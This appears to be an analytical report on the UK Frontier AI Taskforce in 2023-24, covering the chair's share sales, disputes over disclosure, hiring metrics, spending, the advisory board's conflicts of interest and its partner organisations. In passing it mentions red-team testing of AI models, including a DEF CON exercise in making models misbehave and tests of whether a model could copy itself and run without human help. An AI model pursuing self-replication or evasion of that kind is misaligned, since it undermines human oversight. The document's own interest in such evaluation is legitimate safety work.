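The Taskforce was only 11 weeks old, so it had little to report except hiring. Hogarth continued the series of reports after the Taskforce became an institute, and by May 2024 he could report the results of tests on publicly available models and a free software tool for running such tests. The later reports are better evidence of performance because the organisation had done more by then.

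GOV.UK labels both of the Taskforce's reports "Independent report", which is harder to defend. The label may have been chosen because Hogarth was an outsider rather than a career official. But as chair he was assessing his own organisation's work, which is what the Taskforce mainly criticised AI companies for doing.

Members of the Lords committee, who had read the Taskforce's first report, did more to test it than ministers did, and their questions drew out information that the Taskforce's reports left out. The first report gives the research team's 50 years of experience but no headcount. Five days later, the peers questioned Hogarth for an hour. When they asked for a headcount, he told them there were ten people with real frontier expertise. They also got him to explain what he had spent the money on so far. The UK Parliament statement of 19 September mostly repeated the Taskforce's own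 account of its "rapid progress".

### The chair's investments

Hogarth's own investments put the most strain on the arrangement. He was an active investor who owned shares in several of the companies whose technology the Taskforce was meant to examine. A chair with shares in an AI developer might go easy on it, or be harder on its competitors. The Taskforce also expected to see models before their release, and knowledge of unreleased models is valuable to anyone who trades in AI companies.

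The government could have avoided the problem by appointing somebody with no such interests. At a Commons hearing on 13 December, transcribed in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), Donelan explained why it had not. She told MPs that people claimed everyone who truly understood the most advanced AI would fit into one train carriage. Anybody with the right knowledge would have some conflicts, she said, because otherwise "they would have nothing to do with AI". This is overstated, since some university researchers had no shares in AI companies. Her argument is more persuasive for people who also knew how to build an organisation quickly. The Vaccine Taskforce had accepted a similar risk with Bingham.

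Munby told the same hearing that DSIT officials had dealt with it by first defining the scope of the Taskforce's work. She and Hogarth then went through "every single line of his portfolio" to see which holdings fell inside that scope. The June announcement had already given the general rule that he would sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or tools to make them safe.

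The details come from the register that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology eventually published. It lists four companies within scope:

| Company | What it did | What happened to Hogarth's shares |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Developed the Claude models | Sold |
| Conjecture | Worked on AI safety in London | Sold |
| Lakera | Made security tools for language models | Sold |
| Stability AI | Released open image and language models | Kept, with no personal gain to Hogarth |

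Hogarth sold the shares at their value in June 2023, when he became chair, rather than their value on the day of the sale. If a holding was worth £100,000 in June and £150,000 by the time he found a buyer, he would receive £100,000 and the buyer would presumably keep the difference. This was a good solution because shares in private companies can take months to sell, and Hogarth would not profit if one of the companies did well in the meantime, perhaps after a favourable test.

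The Stability AI arrangement is less clear. According to the register, Hogarth "made arrangements" to receive no personal financial gain from the shares, but there is no explanation of what these were or why he did not sell. He may have been unable to find a buyer, or the company may have had to consent. If the arrangement is binding, it serves the same purpose as a sale, but it does not quite match Munby's statement to MPs in December that Hogarth had agreed to divest "all his holdings" within the scope. Stability AI's head of public policy had sat beside Hogarth at the Lords hearing in September and welcomed his appointment. At that time, nobody outside the process could have known from DSIT that Hogarth was a shareholder.

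Hogarth also sold his shares in Faculty, a British AI company that became one of the Taskforce's partners, although officials had judged the company to be outside the scope. The sale was wise because the method had a weakness. The scope covered companies that make or secure foundation models, but not firms that might be paid to help test them. The register does not date the sale, so it is unclear whether he still owned the shares when the partnership began.

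Hogarth agreed to take no part in any decision about buying from a company in which he had a financial interest. He also promised not to pass non-public information from the Taskforce to his outside interests. At Plural, he would stay out of decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within scope. He could still hold a small, passive stake in such companies through an investment fund.

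These rules deal well with financial interests but less well with what Hogarth learned in the job. He could avoid telling his partners at Plural about an unreleased model, but he could not forget what he knew when he judged another technology company whose prospects depended on how quickly AI would improve. Only a complete break from investing, which Bingham came closer to making, would have removed that problem. That would have cost Hogarth much more, and he might have refused the job.

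Hogarth told the Lords that there was "some definite lunacy" in taking an unpaid job and giving up valuable shares to do it. Munby also spoke of a "significant personal cost". The financial incentives to misuse the post were therefore small. Neither the Lords nor the Commons committee accused him of favouring a company.

### The argument over disclosure

The public could not check any of this while the Taskforce existed. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords committee, raised the matter with Hogarth in a friendly way on 12 September. She said that someone from industry would inevitably have conflicts, and that publishing the steps taken to manage them would protect him as much as anybody. Hogarth replied that he welcomed this, and any scrutiny, but thought there was a reason to wait until the sales were complete.

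Stowell wrote to the department on 22 September. Munby (2023) replied on 19 October that she and Hogarth had signed a joint statement setting out the measures, but that it was commercially sensitive and she would not publish it. She summarised the process and offered a meeting, but named no companies. She also described the department as still "putting in place" measures for each holding, four months after Hogarth had started.

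Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), which is mainly about the interests of other people connected with the Taskforce, reported that DSIT did not respond when asked what its conflicts policy meant in practice.

Rebecca Long Bailey, a Labour MP, pressed Munby again at the Commons hearing in December. Munby thought DSIT might give more details once Hogarth had sold the shares, but argued that running updates would be "market moving" for some private companies. When Long Bailey concluded that MPs would just have to take Munby's word for it, Munby replied that this "is ultimately how the conflicts of interest process in Government usually works".

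The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the register on 18 October 2024, nearly a year after Munby's letter. By then the Taskforce had been an institute for more than eleven months and a new government had taken office.

Munby had a reasonable case for some secrecy. Buyers offer less when they know somebody has to sell, and news that a well-known investor is selling shares can hurt a young company trying to raise money. She had also followed the normal procedure and had not given Hogarth special treatment. The information the department eventually published is consistent with her assurance that the process was thorough.

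But her argument was a much better reason to withhold prices and terms than to withhold names. The sale price was fixed at its June 2023 level, so a fall in the market value was not supposed to change what Hogarth received. And an investor who sells because a public job requires it reveals little about the company. DSIT could have told the Lords in October 2023 that the four companies were Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI, and withheld the other details until the sales were done.

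This makes the committee's side of the argument stronger. Stowell had asked for an account of the steps taken, which is roughly what the register provides. It still doesn't give dates of sale, sizes of holdings or names of buyers, so readers have to trust the department on a fair amount. During the months when Hogarth was negotiating access to companies' models, Parliament did not know what his interests were, so it could not ask whether he should step back from any particular decision.

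The issue has since come up again over Matt Clifford keeping the chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency while taking a senior role at Anthropic. In a published letter, a parliamentary committee asked whether the government would consider any conflict of interest too serious for recusal to resolve.

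## State capacity: hiring researchers and spending the £100 million

Hogarth told the Lords' Communications and Digital Committee on 12 September 2023 that the Taskforce's "core objective is state capacity". He meant the expertise, staff and equipment that would let the government understand and test advanced AI itself. A government without these can still legislate on AI, but it has to take companies' word for what their models can do. In her November letter to the committee, Donelan argued that governments needed to understand AI better to make effective policy on it.

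Hogarth's example of state capacity was fertility treatment. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in 1978, and Parliament passed a law on IVF in 1990, after a report by a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. Hogarth thought Britain had regulated IVF well because much of the expertise was in universities and the public sector, so the people deciding on limits could consult scientists who knew the field but did not work for companies selling the treatment. Jean Innes, who was about to become head of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, pointed out at the same hearing that the government had had 12 years to think about IVF and would not get 12 years for AI.

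By 2023 much of the leading expertise in AI had moved to companies. Hogarth named Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as researchers who had left academia and raised money through start-ups for computing power and data. He estimated that investment in companies trying to build "super-intelligent" AI had grown from $20 million to $20 billion in a decade. The companies spent some of that money on salaries that neither universities nor the government could match.

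Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, attributed the government's position to a "lack of will" in the public sector to lead on innovation. The Frontier AI Taskforce quoted him in its first progress report, replied that it had "an abundance of will", and cited its hiring as proof.

### Counting years of experience

The Taskforce measured its progress by adding up its researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. In June, by its account, the department had one such researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience. Rajkumar had interrupted a PhD in April to advise Donelan. The total had passed 50 years by 7 September, and the Taskforce reported 150 on 30 October.

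The total therefore rose about seventeenfold in the first 11 weeks and threefold in the next seven. But the Taskforce added experience faster in the second period, at roughly 14 years a week compared with four in the first. The first multiple is so large mainly because the June total was only three years.

The Taskforce's baseline also covered only DSIT, which was four months old in June. The Taskforce did not count technical staff elsewhere in government, so its figures measure how much expertise the new department gained but not how much the state already had.

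Total experience is the number of researchers multiplied by their average experience, so the same total can describe very different teams. Here are three imaginary ones:

| Imaginary team | Total experience | Equivalent in full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| 10 full-time researchers with 5 years each | 50 years | 10 |
| 25 full-time researchers with 2 years each | 50 years | 25 |
| 2 professors with 20 years each, working one day a week, and 2 full-time researchers with 5 years each | 50 years | 2.4 |

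The team of 25 could run the most tests. The two professors might design better tests, but they would have only two full-time colleagues to run them.

In September the Taskforce seems to have been close to the first of these teams. The ten experts Hogarth told the peers about ranged from PhD level to professors and had just over 50 years of experience between them, an average of about five years each.

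The October figure of 150 years is harder to interpret. At five years each, it would mean 30 researchers, but when an MP asked how many AI researchers DSIT employed, the department replied that it had 14 in the Taskforce and intended to hire more. The copy of this answer on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, is undated. DSIT must have written it after 7 September, because it used the Taskforce's new name, and probably after Hogarth's appearance on 12 September, when he counted ten researchers. If the same 14 people had 150 years between them, they averaged nearly 11 years each, about twice the September average.

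DSIT may have replied before most of the autumn's recruits arrived, or those recruits may have been more senior. The Taskforce may also have counted people whom DSIT left out, such as part-timers or staff on secondment from partner organisations. It did not always distinguish its own team from its partners. In October it credited "our research team and partners" with hundreds of papers, and one of the three recent papers it gave as examples was on the website of a partner, the Collective Intelligence Project.

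The Taskforce seems unlikely to have had a full-time team of 30 in October 2023. The AI Security Institute reported in May 2024 that it had "over 30 technical researchers", so a team of 30 in October would have barely grown in nearly seven months of active recruitment, unless many people had left. The figures better fit a smaller team with some very experienced members, not all of them full-time.

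The Taskforce did not define frontier experience either. Ten people with an average of five years' experience would typically have started in about 2018, two years before OpenAI introduced GPT-3, so the total must have included much earlier machine learning research. Counting that research is reasonable because many of the skills carry over. But ten years spent on image recognition could then count for more than two years spent building GPT-4, even though the person who had worked on GPT-4 would probably be more useful to a team testing language models.

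Some essential staff added little or nothing to the total. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* describes two posts that the Taskforce advertised in October, one for a senior research engineer who knew how to train, adapt and evaluate the latest models, and one for a senior software engineer who would build tools when the team could not buy good enough ones. An excellent software engineer might have no experience of frontier research, but the researchers would work more slowly without one. The total also left out the civil servants, though Hogarth wrote in September that building their team had been as important as building the technical one.

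The measure still had some merit. The Taskforce was short of experienced researchers, and a simple headcount would have rewarded it for filling posts with anybody available. But the Taskforce could easily have published a headcount as well, along with the number of part-timers, so that readers could see how large a team they were paying for.

In September the Taskforce planned to "scale up the team by another order of magnitude", without specifying whether it was counting people or years of experience. It was starting from ten people and 50 years of experience, so a tenfold increase would mean 100 people or 500 years. The total reached 150 years in October, and the institute had about 30 researchers in May 2024, so each was about 30% of the tenfold figure. The Taskforce had set no deadline, so it did not miss a target, but it became an institute long before it came near either figure.

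### The recruits and their terms

The Taskforce's best-known recruits joined on very different terms.

Yarin Gal, who ran a machine learning group at Oxford, agreed to become research director while remaining an associate professor there. This was probably the most important research appointment, because a research director influences what a team investigates and whom it hires. Gal was still one of the institute's research directors the following May.

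David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge who worked on deep learning and on making AI systems act as people intend, helped the Taskforce plan its research in the eight weeks before the summit. His reputation gave the Taskforce credibility with other researchers, but he was closer to a temporary adviser than a permanent member of staff.

Jade Leung joined from OpenAI in October, having led its work on the governance of very advanced AI, including regulation, international agreements and safety procedures for the company's future models. Leung therefore knew first-hand how a leading developer made safety decisions, which few people in government did. By May 2024 Leung was the institute's chief technology officer.

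Rumman Chowdhury joined at about the same time to work on AI's social effects and on tools and methods for testing it. Chowdhury had led a large public exercise at the DEF CON hacking conference that summer, in which people tried to make AI models misbehave, and had earlier run Twitter's machine learning ethics team. The Taskforce announced that Chowdhury was joining "from Humane Intelligence" but, in the same report, described Chowdhury as that organisation's current chief executive, so the post was presumably part-time.

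Of these four, only Leung clearly left another job to join. The Taskforce did not state the hours or pay for any of them. It did not name most of its other researchers, who included people with experience at DeepMind, Microsoft and several non-profit safety organisations. Hogarth told the peers that he had been trying to get people to leave universities and AI companies, so these less prominent recruits may well have done more of the full-time work.

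### Competing with private pay

Hogarth said that the people he wanted could earn ten times as much by staying in the private sector. Suppose a company would pay a researcher £1 million a year and the government would pay £100,000. A team of 100 would cost £10 million a year at the government's rate and £100 million, the Taskforce's entire initial budget, at the company's. If the Treasury had allowed it to pay private rates, the Taskforce could have afforded a few researchers but not the team it wanted.

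In its October report, the Taskforce wrote, "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." It offered researchers the chance to join the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier models. Besides higher pay, AI companies offered prestige and the chance to learn from the best people in the field. The Taskforce tried to reduce that advantage by promising its researchers access to the companies' models and enough computing power to study them. Recruits could also expect world leaders to see their work at a summit only weeks away.

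Much of the recruiting was informal. Hogarth wrote in the first progress report, "We need more Nitarshans!" After visiting the San Francisco Bay Area, he reported that people there had been supporting the Taskforce without its knowledge. Some researchers had been telling their contacts to join, and other people had used their goodwill with company leaders to promote its work. This was a cheap and quick way to find people in a small field, but it favoured those who already knew one another and thought the risks were serious, which may have narrowed the range of opinion in the team.

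The Taskforce also competed for academics by letting them keep their university posts, which meant they had less to give up. The department had to check recruits from industry for financial interests. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Munby told MPs in December that DSIT had set up a team to do this for the Taskforce, with checks that depended on each person's influence on policy. She did not promise to publish the leadership team's outside interests, so the public had little way to check whether a recruit from an AI company still had shares in it.

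An appeal to public service may help more with recruiting staff than with keeping them. In its annual accounts for 2023–24, DSIT (2024) listed 11 main risks to the whole department, including that staff would lack the right skills and that constant urgency would cause burn-out and make it hard to recruit and keep people. The Taskforce was in a particularly difficult position because it advertised its urgency as one of its attractions.

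### The single-discipline objection

Baroness Harding told Hogarth that he seemed to be building "a single-discipline task force rather than a multidiscipline one". She thought that great scientific innovations came from different disciplines working together, and did not see how AI researchers alone could devise good safeguards. She pointed out that Warnock, Hogarth's own example, was a philosopher and not a biologist.

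Hogarth replied that the Taskforce was already bringing AI researchers together with the government's national security experts. Until then, companies had been trying to work out the security implications of their own software without those experts' help. He described the collaboration as a first step and admitted there was "a long way to go".

The taskforce had a good practical reason to hire AI researchers first. Hogarth explained later in the hearing that a team testing how much a model could help a hacker has to do more than ask it questions. The team may need to train the model further and find ways to extend its abilities, because a determined attacker could do the same. A security specialist without experience of AI models could not do this alone.

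But Harding was right that an AI researcher could not do the whole job either. To judge whether a model's advice on making a biological weapon is dangerous, the team needs someone who knows which steps are difficult and whether the advice would work. The Taskforce relied on outside partners and advisers for much of that knowledge. The team's expertise broadened somewhat after the hearing, as Chowdhury's appointment in October added more on social harm and Leung's added more on governance.

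The Taskforce's own measure, total years of experience in frontier AI research, encouraged the narrowness that worried Harding. Neither an ethicist nor a biologist with 20 years' experience of dangerous viruses would have added to that total.

In December, Stephen Metcalfe MP asked what DSIT was doing for the great majority of its staff who did not work on AI. About 120 of its 2,000 or so people were in dedicated AI teams. Munby replied that every civil servant was to have seven hours of training on data that year, and that the government needed both this basic knowledge and a few people close to the cutting edge. The Taskforce supplied only the specialists. Seven hours is very little training for an official who has to decide whether to believe a specialist's test results.

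### Compute

The Taskforce wanted to give its researchers the same resources they would have at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. It worked with the prime minister's data science team, 10DS, to get them computing power for adapting models and studying how models work internally, but did not publish how much they had. It also helped DSIT and the University of Bristol to set up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with thousands of advanced chips. Donelan told MPs in December that it would come into use in summer 2024, well after the Taskforce had ended.

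### Where the money went

In April the UK government described the £100 million as "initial start-up funding", to be spent on AI infrastructure and public services. When Harding asked Hogarth in September how he intended to spend it, Hogarth said "primarily on recruiting expert AI researchers into government". He expected those researchers to assess risks, help apply AI to public services and keep Britain at the forefront of AI.

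Harding remarked that £100 million would pay for quite a lot of researchers, even expensive ones. Baroness Stowell said she assumed it was not all going on salaries. Hogarth replied that he was only telling her what he had spent it on so far. He did not say how much he had spent or how he planned to spend the rest.

Salaries had certainly used little of the £100 million by then. Even if all ten researchers had worked the full 11 weeks on £1 million a year each, they would have cost about £2.1 million. The Taskforce also had to pay officials and commission work from partners, but it probably still had most of the money.

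Stowell also asked what the public would get in return. Hogarth said he would feel he had done a good job if the average British person felt safer and saw "a tangible benefit in day-to-day life". These are better tests of value for money than years of experience, but they are much harder to apply after a few months, and the Taskforce did not report on either.

DSIT does not appear to have published what the Taskforce alone spent. Its accounts divide the core department's spending among a few broad headings. The Taskforce's costs were probably part of the £226.7 million for "Support for the Digital, Broadcasting and Media sectors", because the department later put money for the AI Safety Institute under that heading. The accounts run to the end of March 2024, so even a separate line for AI safety would have combined the Taskforce's spending with that of the institute's first five months.

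According to a budget memorandum that DSIT (2024) published in August, other government departments had transferred money to DSIT to support the April 2023 announcement, so at least part of the £100 million came from existing budgets elsewhere. Several departments were also contributing to the institute in 2024–25, and the capital budget for these contributions was £6.5 million higher than the year before. The government was therefore still funding the April promise after the Taskforce had gone, and DSIT described the purpose in the original terms, as helping Britain to "build and adopt the next generation of safe AI".

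It is also unclear how the money was divided in November, after the split Markson reported between DSIT and the institute. Safety research has since received much more. In October 2026 the government promised the successor body an extra £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

DSIT took 18 days to answer a Freedom of Information request for the total cost of the AI Safety Summit. Its *Response* (2024) put the department's costs at £27.7 million, more than a quarter of the sum it had announced for the Taskforce, but did not specify whether any of this came out of the Taskforce's budget.

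## The external advisory board

On 7 September 2023 the Taskforce announced the seven members of its advisory board, which provided some of the expertise its researchers lacked. An organisation is free to ignore its advisory board's opinions. A company's board of directors, however, can refuse a budget or dismiss the chief executive, and an auditor checks the organisation's work and reports on it to somebody else. The Ministry of Defence similarly says that its own AI ethics panel offers advice, scrutiny and challenge but cannot make decisions.

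Ministers were equally modest about the board's role, telling Parliament on 19 September that its members would "guide and shape" the Taskforce's work. Nine days later, Camrose wrote that they would help to guide safety research before the summit. Other people made the decisions. Hogarth reported to the prime minister and the Technology Secretary, a senior official in DSIT oversaw the civil servants, and Munby was accountable for the spending. The board could tell Hogarth if it thought the Taskforce was testing for the wrong dangers, but it could not make him change course.

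The Taskforce named a vice-chair of the board but no chair, so Hogarth presumably chaired it himself. If he did, the board was even less suited to supervising him.

### The missing record

DSIT does not appear to have published terms of reference or minutes for the board, or any freedom-of-information response about it. It is therefore unclear how often the seven members met, or whether they ever met as a group.

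In October 2023 an MP asked for the terms of reference of both the Taskforce and the AI Council. Scully replied in *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023) that Council members served for up to three years, but he did not give the Taskforce's terms of reference. He referred to the Taskforce as the Foundation Model Taskforce, a name ministers had dropped seven weeks earlier. Four days after his reply, the Taskforce published its second progress report, which does not mention the board.

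Other government advisers on AI left better records. The Ministry of Defence publishes its panel's terms of reference, membership and minutes. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a DSIT body concerned with how organisations use data and AI, also published minutes of its advisory board. At one meeting, the agenda included the terms of reference, and the interim chair confirmed that nobody had declared new interests.

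DSIT let that board lapse in the same month that it announced the Taskforce's. Camrose (2023), in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, wrote that the members' fixed terms had ended and that the centre would use a broader pool of experts. According to The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*, the board's interim chair, Lawrence, said nobody had discussed this with him beforehand. Another former member, speaking anonymously, said that the board had kept minutes and worked openly, and that its members' varied backgrounds and expertise had helped make the centre independent. The Record adds that members were appointed through the standard public appointments process. A DSIT spokesperson said the department was now looking for expertise "beyond a formal Board structure", though it had just set up a new board for the Taskforce.

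DSIT could have published the dates of meetings and the members' declared interests without giving away any secrets. The head of an intelligence agency could hardly speak freely if DSIT was going to publish every remark, which is a reason to remove sensitive passages from the minutes.

### The seven members

The Frontier AI Taskforce introduced the members in its first progress report. The table is based mainly on its descriptions.

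| Member | Main post in September 2023 | Relevant experience |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor at the Université de Montréal and scientific director of Mila, an AI research institute | Pioneering work on deep learning, the method behind modern AI models |
| Paul Christiano | Co-founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit | Research on alignment, or making AI systems act as people intend; formerly ran a team at OpenAI |
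| Matt Collins | Deputy National Security Adviser for Intelligence, Defence and Security | 18 years in the civil service, including work on online harms and crime |
| Anne Keast-Butler | Director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency | Countering terrorists, cyber-criminals and hostile states |
| Alex van Someren | Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security | Earlier career as a technology entrepreneur and investor |
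| Helen Stokes-Lampard | Family doctor and professor at the University of Birmingham | Front-line medicine; had chaired the Royal College of General Practitioners |
| Matt Clifford, vice-chair | The prime minister's joint representative for the summit and chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | Co-founder of Entrepreneur First, which invests in start-ups |

Ministers called this the "External Advisory Board". It was external to the Taskforce, but Collins, Keast-Butler and van Someren were serving officials and Clifford held two public posts. Only Bengio, Christiano and Stokes-Lampard came from outside government.

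Bengio was the best-known member. He had won the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Hogarth told the Lords that Bengio "basically invented deep learning", though Hinton and LeCun also helped develop it. In a statement that BusinessCloud quoted, Bengio said there had been massive investment in making AI more capable but "not nearly enough" in protecting the public, through either safety research or governance.

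Ministers made Clifford vice-chair so that he could connect the Taskforce's work with preparations for the summit. This was practical because the Taskforce was preparing research to show there, but it also gave Clifford his own reasons to want results by November, a deadline that did not necessarily suit the research.

Stokes-Lampard fitted the Taskforce's original purpose better than its new one. The University of Birmingham said she was relieved that people planning for more advanced AI were considering medicine and social care. She hoped to explain what patients needed from the technology and how best to use it. The university expected board members to contribute on public-sector use and effects on society as well as on safety. But the mission statement that the Taskforce published on the day it announced her appointment was only about evaluating risk.

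Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* reports that the government jokingly added "IYKYK" ("if you know you know") to its description of Collins in the official announcement.

### Why researchers sat with security officials

The Taskforce chose this mixture because it saw some risks from frontier AI, such as cyber and biological attacks, as matters of national security. On 12 September, Hogarth described the board to the Communications and Digital Committee as another way to bring AI researchers together with the security experts the state already employed.

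AI researchers and national security officials needed each other's knowledge to judge the danger well. For example, a researcher might find that a model will explain how to break into a certain kind of computer network. An intelligence officer may know that criminals have been doing this for years without help, so the model adds little, or that they have been held back by one difficult step that the model has just explained. Hogarth thought that Bengio, Christiano, Keast-Butler and Collins had never sat on an advisory board together before.

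Keast-Butler was probably useful to the Taskforce because, as director of GCHQ, she had the authority to lend it specialists and let them share what they knew. She was unlikely to spend much time on individual test results. A more junior expert would have had more time for them but would not have had that authority.

By the Taskforce's own reasoning, the board had a gap in biological expertise. The opening paragraph of its progress report listed biology as one of two threats, but the Taskforce did not describe any of the board's seven members as a specialist in biological weapons or dangerous diseases. It had to get that knowledge from elsewhere in government and from partner organisations.

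The Record noted that national authorities already covered both cybersecurity and biosecurity. This is a better argument for putting some of those authorities on the Taskforce's board than for considering the Taskforce unnecessary.

### No ethicist and nobody from civil society

Baroness Harding pointed to a different gap at the hearing, telling Hogarth she was struck that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society (charities, campaign groups and other organisations outside government and business). She and several colleagues had just spent six months on online safety law, which covered protecting vulnerable people in everyday life as well as national security. She wanted to know how the Taskforce would address such problems.

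Hogarth asked for patience, since he had been in the job for only 11 weeks, and said the Taskforce would announce more members later. He argued that the security risks were urgent and that, if the government mishandled them, they would affect ordinary people, as the 2017 attack on the NHS had done. He cited Stokes-Lampard as someone who brought a different point of view. The Taskforce had wanted a doctor who could describe what happens when a patient turns up "having diagnosed themselves with ChatGPT".

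Harding accepted this answer but asked him to reflect on the broader social and cultural problems. Stokes-Lampard brought experience that nobody else on the board had. A family doctor sees how people use chatbots, including people who are ill, worried or easily misled. But her expertise was in medicine, and she could not be expected to speak for workers, schoolchildren or people an algorithm had wrongly accused of benefit fraud. Hogarth might also have mentioned Collins's work on online harms, which was closer to Harding's concern.

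Camrose later told peers that the board's members came from the national security community, industry and "the third sector" (charities and other non-profits). Christiano's organisation, ARC, fitted the last description because it was a non-profit, but it specialised in AI safety, so his membership did little to meet Harding's objection.

The Taskforce had promised to add more members, which would have addressed this, but there is no sign that it did. On 2 November the UK government announced that the board would advise the AI Safety Institute. It described the board as "industry heavyweights from national security to computer science", but named no new members. In his report of February 2024, Hogarth listed two new research directors among the main announcements, one of them to lead work on effects on society, but no new board members.

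Hogarth recruited security officials first because the work was urgent, but that does not explain why he added no ethicist in the weeks that followed. An unpaid or part-time adviser would have cost very little of the £100 million. The Taskforce did hire Rumman Chowdhury to work on social harms, which was arguably more useful than adding another adviser. But an employee is in a weaker position to question the organisation's priorities than an outsider with a reputation of their own.

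### Christiano and ARC Evals

Paul Christiano's seat on the board raises the hardest question about conflicts of interest. The Taskforce announced his appointment on the same day as a partnership with ARC Evals, a team that tested AI models for dangerous abilities. ARC Evals was part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano had co-founded. The progress report includes both announcements but doesn't mention this connection, so readers had to infer it from the shared initials.

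The conflict could have arisen without any dishonesty. Suppose the board discussed which model abilities the Taskforce should test first, and Christiano recommended testing whether a model could copy itself and keep running without human help. This might have been excellent advice, but it would also have favoured ARC Evals, which specialised in such tests, and raised the standing of a method his colleagues had developed.

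In the Taskforce's defence, very few people outside the companies had tested unreleased frontier models. ARC Evals had done so for OpenAI and Anthropic, so the Taskforce would have wanted its help whoever was on the board, and would have wanted Christiano's advice even if ARC Evals had not existed. The board had no power to award contracts, and the Taskforce did not mention any payment in its announcement.

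The usual solution is for the adviser to declare the interest and leave the room when it comes up. Hogarth agreed to a similar rule for companies in which he had a financial interest. Christiano may well have done the same, but without minutes or a register of interests, outsiders could not tell. The overlap seems acceptable in such a small field, but the Taskforce's failure to acknowledge it is harder to excuse, because one sentence would have been enough.

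### Outside interests and effective altruism

In October 2023 Byline Times published an investigation by The Citizens, a non-profit group of journalists, into the people around the Taskforce. A longer version, The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), described those people as "riddled with conflicts of interest". Of the seven board members, both versions concentrated on Clifford, Bengio and Christiano.

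- Clifford had taken a sabbatical from Entrepreneur First, which had raised £130 million the year before. The investors included Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of the founders of DeepMind, whose models the Taskforce wanted to examine.
- Bengio's institute, Mila, had received $10 million from Google in three grants since 2016. Bengio had also co-founded Element AI, which the software company ServiceNow bought in 2020. ServiceNow agreed to pay $10 million to key employees, including Bengio, who stayed on as a research adviser. It also supplied the NHS and several government departments.
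- Christiano had worked at OpenAI until 2021. In 2017 he was also a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, when it gave OpenAI $30 million. He was then living with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who later advised ARC.

Some of these links are weaker than they look. Hassabis had invested in Clifford's company, not the other way round, so a good test result for DeepMind would not have made Clifford richer, though he might not have wanted to annoy an investor. Google's grants went to a large research institute. ServiceNow's sales to the government had little to do with testing frontier models.

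A much better question was whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, because the Taskforce was negotiating for access to the company's models. Byline Times asked DSIT, which could easily have answered yes or no but did not respond.

The investigation's other main concern was effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with the money and time available. Many of its supporters consider an AI catastrophe one of the world's most serious risks, and its donors have funded much of the research on that risk. Byline Times called Christiano an "evangelist" for the movement. It also reported that Krueger, who was advising the Taskforce on its research, had received about $2.3 million from organisations connected with the movement and had helped Mila get another $2.4 million from Open Philanthropy.

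The Citizens argued that large technology companies benefited from talk of a distant apocalypse because it distracted from the harm they were already doing. That may be true of the talk, but the Taskforce was asking the same companies to let officials inspect their unreleased products, which seems unlikely to have benefited them.

A belief is not a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense either. Christiano's concern about extreme risks was one of the reasons to ask for his advice. The Citizens had a stronger case when it asked why the Taskforce had not also chosen experts with a different outlook. People who share donors and friends may come to agree on which dangers matter most, and a board without an ethicist or campaigner had fewer members likely to disagree. This is essentially Harding's objection, and it does not depend on anyone having acted improperly.

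The closest thing to an official answer is Munby's letter of 19 October about Hogarth's interests, which the UK Parliament published. She wrote that all appointments to the Taskforce complied with DSIT's normal conflicts policy, but gave no details about the board.

The government was later more open about Clifford. In January 2025, Clark told MPs that Clifford had become the prime minister's unpaid AI Opportunities Adviser, and that the government had published his outside interests and the steps he had agreed to take to address them (Clark, 2025, *Matt Clifford*).

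### Where the members' work led

Bengio later took on the most substantial job of the board's members. At the summit, eight weeks after he joined the board, countries agreed to support a report on the state of scientific knowledge about advanced AI. The UK government commissioned Bengio to chair the group writing it, with a secretariat inside the new AI Safety Institute. The report was to summarise existing research without recommending policies, so that governments that disagreed about what to do could work from the same evidence. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page, an interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full one in January 2025. An international panel advises Bengio under published principles and procedures, which the Taskforce's own board seems to have lacked.

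Clifford wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and in 2026 joined Anthropic to manage its relations with governments outside North America. He intended to remain chair of ARIA, which funds ambitious scientific research with public money. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister on 4 September that this created "a clear conflict of interest" (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

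ARIA was an Anthropic customer, as The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports. The responsible department had already reviewed and accepted Clifford's holding both jobs, on condition that he stayed out of any ARIA business where they might conflict. He still announced his resignation from ARIA five days after joining Anthropic, and agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor. The Next Web found no evidence that he had acted improperly. Onwurah welcomed the resignation but asked to see the department's assessments of the conflict.

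## The eleven partner organisations and their work

By the end of October 2023 the Taskforce had eleven partner organisations. It relied on them for skills that its small team lacked, including the biological expertise missing from its advisory board. It called all these arrangements partnerships, although one was a six-week contract worth more than £400,000 and another was a loan of two people from a non-profit.

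### Kinds of partnership

Under a paid contract, DSIT hired an organisation to do a defined piece of work by a fixed date. A secondment is a temporary loan of staff to another organisation. Other partners did research alongside the Taskforce's team, built software with it or put it in touch with more scientists.

| Partner | First named in 2023 | Form of the partnership, as far as it is known |
|---|---|---|
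| ARC Evals | 7 September | Joint research before the summit |
| Trail of Bits | 7 September | Paid contract |
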